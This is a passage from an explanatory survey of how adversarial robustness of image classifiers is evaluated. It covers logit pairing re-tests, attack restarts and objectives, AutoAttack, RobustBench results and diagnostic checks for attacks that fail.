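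Engstrom and colleagues also found a weakness in the training method. Mądry and colleagues train a model to give the right label to the most damaging altered copy of each image that an attack can find. The version of adversarial logit pairing that Engstrom and colleagues analysed applies the labelling loss to the unaltered images, so the attacked copies affect training only through the pairing penalty. It also generates those copies by aiming at a particular wrong label, which may not produce the most damaging copy.

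### Separating stronger runs from more runs

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three methods on several datasets. Kannan and colleagues had not released their models for clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. These were not exact copies, and the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing scored 70.6% under the original attack settings, well below the published 86.4%. They then searched for a stronger attack by varying the step size and the number of steps, and ran it from many random starts.

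The results below are robust accuracies on 1,000 MNIST test images. "Half" adversarial training uses equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, and "full" uses only attacked images.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
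| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Full, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, the stronger single run lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. Neither change alone would have fully shown how weak the defence was. A tester who used the stronger run without restarts would have reported 39.0%, which still looks like partial robustness. The same two changes lowered the accuracy of full adversarial training by only 2.5 and 4.7 points.

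The second attack uses five times as many steps as the first, and each step is about twenty times as large, so the table does not show how much of the effect came from each change. The share due to restarts also depends on the order of the changes, because Mosbach and colleagues did not report 10,000 restarts of the weaker run. The amount of searching clearly increased, from 40 steps per image in the first attack to as many as two million in the last.

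### How the rankings changed

On MNIST, adversarial training beat logit squeezing under every attack, so the small search gave the right ranking but hid the size of the gap. On the two colour datasets, the small search ranked the wrong defence first. The default attack there took 10 steps of size 2, and the strongest took 400 steps of size 4 from each of 100 starts. The perturbation limit was 16, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which helps explain why even adversarial training scored low.

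| Dataset and training method | Unaltered images | 10 steps, one run | 400 steps, one run | 400 steps, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, full adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
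| Tiny ImageNet, full adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

At the default settings, logit squeezing had the highest robust accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 networks that Mosbach and colleagues tested. It was also more accurate on unaltered images than any adversarially trained network, and took much less computation to train. A tester who used only those settings would have had good reason to choose it. Under the strongest attack, its robust accuracy was 1.7%, about a quarter of what adversarial training achieved.

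The stronger single run accounted for 20 of the 25 points of that fall. Restarts were still needed to settle the ranking, because after one run of 400 steps logit squeezing was at 7.0% and the two adversarially trained networks were at 7.6% and 8.0%. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way.

Kannan and colleagues released the Tiny ImageNet model themselves, so a faulty re-creation cannot explain its fall from 31.8% to 3.6%. However, the comparison with adversarial training is less even than it looks, because the released model was pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, while Mosbach and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network from scratch. That difference may explain much of the gap on unaltered images, but the robustness claim still fails.

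These comparisons tested every network with the same attack and the same budget, but they were unfair because the default search missed far more failures on some networks than on others. On CIFAR-10, it overstated the accuracy of logit squeezing by at least 25 percentage points and that of full adversarial training by at least 9.

### Why most starts failed

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images along two random directions. For clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the plots often showed many separate peaks. In this form of gradient masking, PGD climbs the nearest peak, but most of the peaks were too low for the model to make a mistake there.

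To see how often a run succeeded, they ran PGD from 10,000 random starts on single MNIST images and drew a histogram of the final losses. The loss here is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right digit. They marked the value $-\ln(0.1)$, about 2.3, on each histogram. Any run that passes this mark has found a failure, because if the right digit has a probability below 0.1, at least one of the other nine must have more than 0.1. (A run can also find a failure without reaching the mark.)

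On some images, only a small part of the histogram lay beyond the mark. A single run on such an image will almost always record it as robust. By the restart formula, if one run in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 runs are almost certain to find the failure. Adversarially trained networks behave more like those on which Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered losses, and restarts affected them much less in the MNIST table.

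Loss plots can usefully warn that a defence may only look strong, but they can't reliably confirm it. On MNIST, the network trained with adversarial logit pairing and no other adversarial training had a local peak in its loss right at the unaltered image, where PGD looks likely to get stuck. It still withstood the strongest attack about as well as the adversarially trained network did.

A smooth plot of the loss can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, revived logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 with a heavy penalty and noisy training images. At a limit of 8 and with 20 steps, their network scored 52.3%, against 45.8% for adversarial training. They plotted the loss around eight images in two random directions and saw no sign of a convoluted surface. Nine runs instead of one lowered accuracy to 49.9%, and they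 concluded that it had levelled off. But when they switched to a different surrogate objective, accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 40.9% at 1,000, and they conceded that under such attacks their network was less robust than the adversarially trained one. Their further plots help to explain why the first ones looked smooth, since the loss hardly changed in a random direction but changed a great deal along the gradient.

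They reported the restarts and the 1,000-step runs separately, so the effect of combining them is unknown, though the MNIST table suggests it can matter. Label smoothing, a related method that trains a model toward less confident answers, has a similar weakness. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that larger steps, restarts and different starting points are the key to breaking it.

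### What was left of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing held up much better than the two methods that need less computation. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy without any other adversarial training. Adding it to half adversarial training raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to full adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Each figure has a sampling error of about two points either way, so these changes don't show a clear benefit or harm.

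The gains on colour images were a little larger. On CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing alone kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for half adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, the network that did best against randomly chosen target labels combined the pairing penalty with half adversarial training, using attacks that aimed at any wrong label. The penalty raised its accuracy against those random targets from 17.9% to 20.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 54.7% to 37.4%.

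Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains were real. The penalty may remove some failures or only make them harder for PGD to reach, and either would raise the measured accuracy. Even 10,000 runs cannot rule out the second explanation. If only one start in 100,000 leads to a failure, 10,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. Even if they are real, the gains are far smaller than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet.

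### A cheaper attack lowered the bound again

On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues released their networks and invited other researchers to break them with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) did so with a method that uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and measures how the model's scores respond. One run of at most 20,000 model calls lowered the accuracy under attack of the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing to 2.6%. The 5.0% from 10,000 restarts of PGD was therefore also too high, and 2.6% is still only an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack.

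The new attack was not stronger on every network. It left accuracy at 6.1% on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, where PGD with restarts had reached 4.1%, and at 7.2% on the squeezed CIFAR-10 network, where PGD had reached 1.7%. Avoiding exact gradients does not by itself make an attack strong either. On the squeezed MNIST network, Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on many slightly altered copies of the image, and it left accuracy at 54.1%. SignHunter, which also needs only the model's outputs, left it at 65.7%, hardly better than the default PGD run.

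Logit squeezing may provide some real robustness at smaller limits. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) ran the square-based attack on two CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 8, with 5,000 model calls per image. With logit squeezing and no adversarial training, the networks kept 20.1% and 30.2% accuracy. Without squeezing they kept 0.3% and 0.2%, and with adversarial training alone they kept 54.5% and 59.7%. Kanai and colleagues concluded that keeping the scores small does more than spoil the gradients. But their search used a quarter as many model calls as the one that left the earlier squeezed CIFAR-10 network at 7.2%, and PGD with restarts had already brought that network down to 1.7%. The 20.1% and 30.2% could therefore also be well above the true values.

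## Choosing starting points, objectives and step sizes

The attacks that broke logit pairing used more and longer runs, but a better-designed search can lower measured accuracy without any extra steps. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, has a public leaderboard of attacks on one of its CIFAR-10 networks. A simple attack with a single run of 1,000 steps left that network at 56.53% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues divided 1,000 steps into 20 runs of 50, tuned the other settings and got 54.05%. The tuning took extra runs, which comparisons of this kind usually don't count. They also report that the most common settings, a cross-entropy objective and a fixed step of about a tenth of the perturbation limit, were not the best choice for any network they had tested in a year.

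### What the search maximises

Three surrogate objectives are common. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, $y$ for the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores. Then

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -z_y + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} \qquad\qquad \text{margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, equal to $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Its gradient is

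$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the model is nearly certain of the right class, $1-p_y$ and every other $p_i$ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD usually uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries are a problem only because computers round them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that with 32-bit numbers, $e^{-x}$ becomes exactly zero once $x$ passes about 103. If the right class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than that, the whole gradient is zero and PGD's step leaves the image unchanged. Rounding can also make the step direction wrong at much smaller gaps.

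Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 changes no labels and makes the model no more robust, but it can reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to almost zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network on which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. A cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 79.67%, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

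The margin, the objective in the first section's example, involves no exponentials. But at each point it depends only on the strongest rival class, so the search may move toward a class that can never get the top score. The margin also scales with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could still cause problems.

Croce and Hein designed the ratio, which they call the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), so that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it. Scores of 10 for the right class and 6 and 5 for the next two give $-0.8$, and so do scores of 1,000, 600 and 500. A search that maximizes the ratio can still stall, because the ratio can rise without the model getting closer to a mistake. For example, if the third score falls from 5 to 0, the ratio rises from $-0.8$ to $-0.4$. The ratio also needs at least three classes.

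The best objective varies between tests on real networks. Across 43 networks, Croce and Hein found that the margin was up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) tested each objective with one run of 100 steps on each of 25 networks. The margin did best on 22, cross-entropy on two, they tied on one, and the ratio never beat the margin. The results probably differ because Croce and Hein's collection included several networks with badly masked gradients, where using an objective that does not depend on scale helps most.

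Even among the 25 networks, the choice of objective could change the result by several points. One network kept 66.67% accuracy under cross-entropy and 60.40% under the margin. Antoniou and colleagues used cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the margin for the last 50. With the same total number of steps, this beat either objective alone on all 25 networks, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching between the margin and the ratio gained almost nothing, presumably because they are so similar.

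### Giving each run its own target

Ordinary restarts change the starting point and keep the objective. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues also changes the objective, giving each run a different wrong class $t$ to aim at. The run maximises

$$z_t - z_y$$

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a linear classifier has three classes, and the attacker can change one number, $\delta$, between −1 and 1. Wrong class A's score minus the right class's score is $-0.6+0.4\delta$. For wrong class B, the difference is $-0.6-0.8\delta$. A's score is closest to the right class's at $\delta=1$, where it is still 0.2 lower. At $\delta=-1$, B's score is 0.2 higher than the right class's.

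The margin depends on whichever rival scores higher, so its graph is a V with the lowest point at $\delta=0$. A run that starts to the right of zero climbs A's line to $\delta=1$, where the model is still correct, while a run that starts to the left climbs B's line and finds the failure. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of finding the failure, and two starts have a $1-0.5^2=75\%$ chance. In a more extreme version, the slope that leads to the failure covers only about 13% of the range, and two runs succeed 25% of the time. MultiTargeted succeeds every time in both versions because one of its two runs climbs B's line from any starting point.

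Gowal and colleagues proved that this holds for any linear model with a convex allowed region (one with no dents or holes), if there is a run for every wrong class. They also ran ordinary PGD twice on each of a million random three-class linear classifiers. When both wrong classes could be reached within the allowed region, PGD always found a failure. When only one could, it found a failure 92.39% of the time. A robust model has few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on the models that a tester most needs to measure well.

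Deep networks are not linear, though adversarial training tends to make them nearly so around each image. At equal cost, the results depended on the network:

| Network | Steps per image | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
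| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On the MNIST network, which is far from linear, many restarts on a single objective did slightly better than MultiTargeted. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted with one run per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of runs. The gains are small, but they could change a ranking. On ImageNet, a network with noise-removing layers appeared more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two appeared about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

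### Starts that differ in the model's output

Random restarts help only if the runs end at different points. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) points out that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small random changes to pixels. Two starting points with quite different pixel values can therefore produce almost the same scores, and the runs from them tend to end at similar points.

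Their remedy is to spread the starting points out in the model's output. For each run, the program draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes two large steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores, whether or not they bring the model closer to a mistake, and starts PGD from there. One run might start where "ship" and "frog" score unusually high, and the next where "truck" scores unusually low.

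Tashiro and colleagues compared random and diversified starts on 100 CIFAR-10 images. With random pixel changes, the scores at two starts were 0.376 apart on average. With diversified starts they were 6.406 apart, about 17 times as far, although the starting images were only about one and a half times as far apart. The end points of the runs also differed more, by 1.091 with diversified starts and 0.572 with random ones.

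They then attacked six published defences with 20 runs of 20 steps:

| Defence | One run | 20 runs, random pixels | 20 runs, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO (fast adversarial training) | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
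| Self-training on extra images | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |

Nineteen extra runs from random pixels lowered accuracy by less than a point on five of the six. These runs tested only one way of choosing starts, so the small drop did not show that the search had converged, though a tester could easily have concluded that it had. The diversified attack used two extra steps per run, which added a tenth more computation, far too little to explain a gap of 17 points.

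Diversified starts do not always beat random ones. In another test, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they did worse than random pixel starts when the attack had a single run, but overtook them as the number of runs grew. On an MNIST network, diversified starts lowered accuracy only from 90.31% to 90.06%.

### Step sizes that adjust themselves

With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, unless the steps are so small that the attack performs poorly. Croce and Hein therefore warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. Their own attack, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice the perturbation limit, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens them when progress slows.

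Auto-PGD uses momentum and checks its progress at fixed fractions of the step budget. In a 100-step run, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step size was not cut at the last check. After each cut, it returns to the best point found so far. The early part of a run therefore explores and the later part refines. A longer run explores for longer because the checks are spaced in proportion to the budget.

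Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using equal compute. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the ratio loss. Where it lost, the network usually had masked gradients, and the best choice was to keep taking the largest steps. A tester who tunes the step size by hand for each network can still sometimes do better than Auto-PGD.

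### AutoAttack and the 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein combined four attacks, none of which needs tuning, into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the ratio makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
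- Square Attack, the method without gradients that lowered the bound on logit squeezing, makes one run of 5,000 model calls.

An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it. The four are deliberately different, and results on individual networks suggest why that matters:

| Network | Published | Cross-entropy | Targeted ratio | FAB | Square | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
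| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, FAB broke none of the images the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack broke about three-quarters of them. The targeted ratio was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

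Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure on 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. They describe AutoAttack's computational budget as similar to the average in the original tests, so most of the difference must come from how the searches worked rather than how large they were. They also tested nine networks with random components, averaging repeated gradient calculations to reduce the noise. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure on seven of these.

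AutoAttack lowered every published figure except one, which was 52.81% against AutoAttack's 52.84%. The original evaluation used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image, about 19 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack takes. On this network, a sufficiently large search made up for the attack's simpler design.

The re-test covers only networks that Croce and Hein could obtain or retrain. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a model, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. Researchers also still use small searches. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one fast training method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

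### Moving effort from hopeless items to promising ones

AutoAttack uses a lot of computation on images for which no attack will succeed. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), Liu, Cheng and colleagues reduced this computation in two ways.

First, their program learns where to start by making one run per image from a diversified start and recording which random class weights led to failures. Within each of the 11 networks they studied, the successful weights tended to go in a consistent direction, but that direction differed between networks. On some, it even helped to begin by raising the correct class's score, perhaps because the gradients were masked. Later runs draw the correct class's weight mostly from the direction that worked, give one other class a strong weight in the direction that worked for it, and leave the remaining weights random.

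Starting direction mattered most on the networks that were hardest to measure. After five runs on the adversarial interpolation network, accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with learned ones and 55.47% with the learned directions reversed. On most of the other networks, learned directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points more than random ones.

Second, before each new run, the program ranks the remaining images by the margin reached so far and drops those at the bottom. It drops a tenth before the second run, a fifth before the third, and eventually 97%. The images it keeps get longer runs, which grow from 25 steps to 50.

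The full method gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 networks, though by only 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes, which is a large reduction for a tester without enough compute to run AutoAttack.

Dropping images can also bias the result. A dropped image still counts as robust, so the measured accuracy remains a valid upper bound, but the bound may be loose when failures lie on isolated peaks. The ranking assumes that an image close to failing after one run is more likely to fail in the next, which does not hold for such failures. In the first section's example with a single number $\delta$, every run that misses the sharp peak ends on the same low peak, and its final value does not reflect the failure nearby. An image in the bottom tenth after its first run gets no second run, although a single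 miss is very weak evidence that the image has no failure.

The bias will also differ between models. It should be small for networks on which all runs end at similar losses, and larger for networks like the logit-squeezed ones, where only a small share of starts succeeded on some images. Using the same pruning rule for both kinds of network could therefore favour the one with the more rugged loss surface.

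Liu and colleagues support their ranking with data from five networks, where most of the images that eventually broke had ranked high early on. But they defined a hard image as one that survived 2,000 steps of a similar attack, so an image that would have broken only after 5,000 steps counts as correctly dropped. A tester can check for such images by running the full search on a random sample of abandoned images. If 100 sampled images all survive, the full search would probably have broken no more than about 3% of the abandoned images.

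### The standard test in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. In April 2026, the highest confirmed score there for CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, was 73.71%. Some researchers shorten the test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used less computation for the other attacks, which raised scores by about half a point compared with RobustBench. This is harmless when every model is tested the same way, but it can matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often less than half a point apart.

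RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The two are equal for most entries, which may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack. For a few, they differ by several points:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |
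| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after training. Under AutoAttack, it raised the score of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used a substitute gradient for the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where the unmodified network scores 42.66%. For the neural ODE, the extra failures came from altering images to attack the network it was built on, then using those images on the neural ODE itself. For k-winners-take-all, most of the extra effort was 30 restarts of Square Attack, which AutoAttack runs only once.

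AutoAttack can also fail because all its objectives are wrong for the model. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that gives every class a matching dummy class. If the model answers "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". An attack that only lowers the score for "cat" tends to push the image into "dummy cat", so the final answer is still right. One such network kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An objective that counted each class and its dummy together cut accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in 1,000 steps that also targeted particular wrong classes. The new objective beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

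## Checking whether the search failed or the model held

A tester who ran only AutoAttack on the dummy-class network would have had no obvious reason to doubt the result, and finding the objective that broke the network took knowledge of the defence. But a tester can often tell that a search is failing without having a better one, because a failing search tends to produce results that a working one could not. The quickest checks need only a few extra runs, so it makes sense to start with them.

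### Letting the search finish

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps for at least a few items, then running the attack again with twice as many steps. If the success rate is still rising, the runs are too short. Attacks need more steps when the allowed change is larger or the step size is smaller. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps when the limit is 8/255 and the step size is 1/255. Attacks without gradients can take more than 100,000 model calls, and in some cases even a gradient attack has needed a million steps.

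The step size needs a separate check, since doubling the number of steps may change nothing if they are the wrong size. The attack that exposed logit squeezing took steps about twenty times as large as the original ones. A tester can try steps several times larger and smaller, and plot the objective for individual images. The objective should rise on most steps. If it jumps up and down, smaller steps may help.

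Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn the plot into a number. Let $B_k$ be the best value of the objective that a run of $n$ steps has reached by step $k$. The share of the run's total improvement that came in its last ten steps is

$$D=\frac{B_n-B_{n-10}}{B_n-B_0}$$

They treat a run as unfinished if $D$ is 0.01 or more. A ten-step run that made any progress has $D = 1$, so it counts as unfinished.

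A search also looks finished when it is stuck. Pintor and colleagues retested defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network so confident that its gradient rounds to zero. $D$ was zero on all ten images they checked, and 50-step PGD left accuracy at 95%. When they computed the objective from the raw scores, accuracy fell to 1%. A curve can also level off between one group of items and the next, as in the earlier example with 1,000 items.

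### Results that a working search cannot produce

Every change to an image allowed at a limit of 8 is also allowed at 16, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit increases. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 images at 8 and only 35 at 16, it has missed at least five failures at the larger limit that it found at the smaller one. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting accuracy against the limit and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, any attack should succeed on every image, since it can turn the image into a picture of something else. They also advise checking that an attack with many steps beats one with a single step.

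These checks catch bugs and badly broken gradients. They are worse at catching a search that finds the plentiful failures at large limits but misses small, isolated failures at the limit the tester cares about.

An attacker who can see the gradients has all the information that an attacker without them has, so if a gradient-free attack does better, the gradient attack can be improved. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide this problem. For example, a gradient attack might break 60 images and a gradient-free attack only 40, but if ten of those 40 survived the gradient attack, it can still be improved.

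In the AutoAttack re-test, Square Attack beat the best gradient attack on the k-winners-take-all network by about 12 points, and later attacks reduced that defence's accuracy much further. But Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks by two points on the adversarially trained MNIST network, whose accuracy has mostly held up. The size of the gap therefore matters, and a small one doesn't show that a defence is weak. Comparing the two kinds of attack can also miss a failing search when neither works. Models with random components often defeat gradient-free attacks too, so Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at one value first. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself is probably faulty.

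The simplest check is to compare the attack with random guessing. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. Finding no adversarial examples this way is only weak evidence that the model is robust, but if random search finds one for an image where projected gradient descent (PGD) failed, something is wrong with the PGD attack.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that completely ineffective defences probably exist that satisfy all of it.

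### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor and colleagues say that researchers mostly neglected the checklist because applying it takes skill and judgement. They tried to automate as much of it as they could. Their method checks for six failures by computing a warning sign for each, but it can't always apply the fix automatically.

| Failure | Warning sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Run the faulty component as normal, but replace its derivative with a simple substitute |
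| Noisy gradients | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random variations |
| Discarded success | The run passed through a failure but ended on a point that is not one | Return the best point of the run |
| Unfinished run | The last ten steps brought 1% or more of the improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real system | Attack the whole system, or a closer stand-in |
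| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective |

The tester orders the checks to save computation. Missing or noisy gradients would make a full attack pointless, so the tester first looks for them on ten random images. After the attack, the tester checks for discarded successes, unfinished runs and wrong targets, and repeats the attack on the affected images after each fix. If the tester finds no problems and the attack still fails, the tester tries an unlimited attack on a few images.

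Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. They also ran Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack inside AutoAttack, with two objectives. The figures are robust accuracies.

| Defence | Main warnings on the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Missing gradients, stuck | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
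| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, unfinished, stuck | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, unfinished | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished, stuck | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the output | Unfinished, stuck | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Wrong target | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
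| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished, stuck | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some of the fixes were simple. The ensemble defence's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to zero when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10. On the random-transformation defence, the original attack had found failures on a third of the images but discarded them, because its code returned only the last point of each run. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. It also hid successes on 12% of the programs in a published attack on a Windows malware detector.

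Auto-PGD repaired several of the evaluations without anyone diagnosing the fault, but a tester could not have known in advance which objective to trust. On the detector, one objective left accuracy at 3% and the other left it at 68%. On deep neural rejection, the ratio objective did badly because the network's scores were often nearly identical, so the denominator was close to zero.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong. They included only two networks with sound evaluations, and the method raised no warning on either. These results are good evidence that the method recognises known mistakes, but little evidence of how often it raises false alarms.

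Their further results raise a concern about false alarms. They ran Auto-PGD on six more recent defences, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each one, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The measured accuracies may still be close to the truth. For one of the six, the network trained on extra images, accuracy was 55% to 59% under Auto-PGD, and Tashiro and colleagues had measured 59.93% after 20 diversified runs. An unlimited attack travels far from the original image and can get stuck there, even on a network where the search within 8/255 works reasonably well. Its failure is a reason to try another objective, but doesn't show how many failures the search has missed.

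The absence of warnings also proves little. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can show that a program is free of certain known bugs but not that it is free of all bugs.

### Planting a failure and looking for it

All of these checks wait for a symptom. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack directly, on a problem with a known answer. Their binarization test alters the defended network so that a failure certainly exists within the allowed limit, then runs the same attack on it. For each test image, it works like this:

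1. **Sample two groups of points.** The program draws 999 random altered versions of the image from inside the allowed region, and usually just one from a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full limit.
2. **Compute their features.** It passes all of these through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. **Train a new last layer.** The new layer has two classes. It must put the original image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other, without a single mistake. The corner point is now a failure that the attack is allowed to reach.
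4. **Make the failure hard to hit.** The program shifts the boundary between the classes until it almost touches the corner point, and rescales the new scores to the range of the old ones.
5. **Run the original attack**, with its original settings, and record whether it finds any failure.
6. **Run a random attack for comparison.** It tries 400 random points.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Every image has a failure to find, so a perfect attack would score 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Most of the network is unchanged, so whatever made the defended network hard to search should usually remain.

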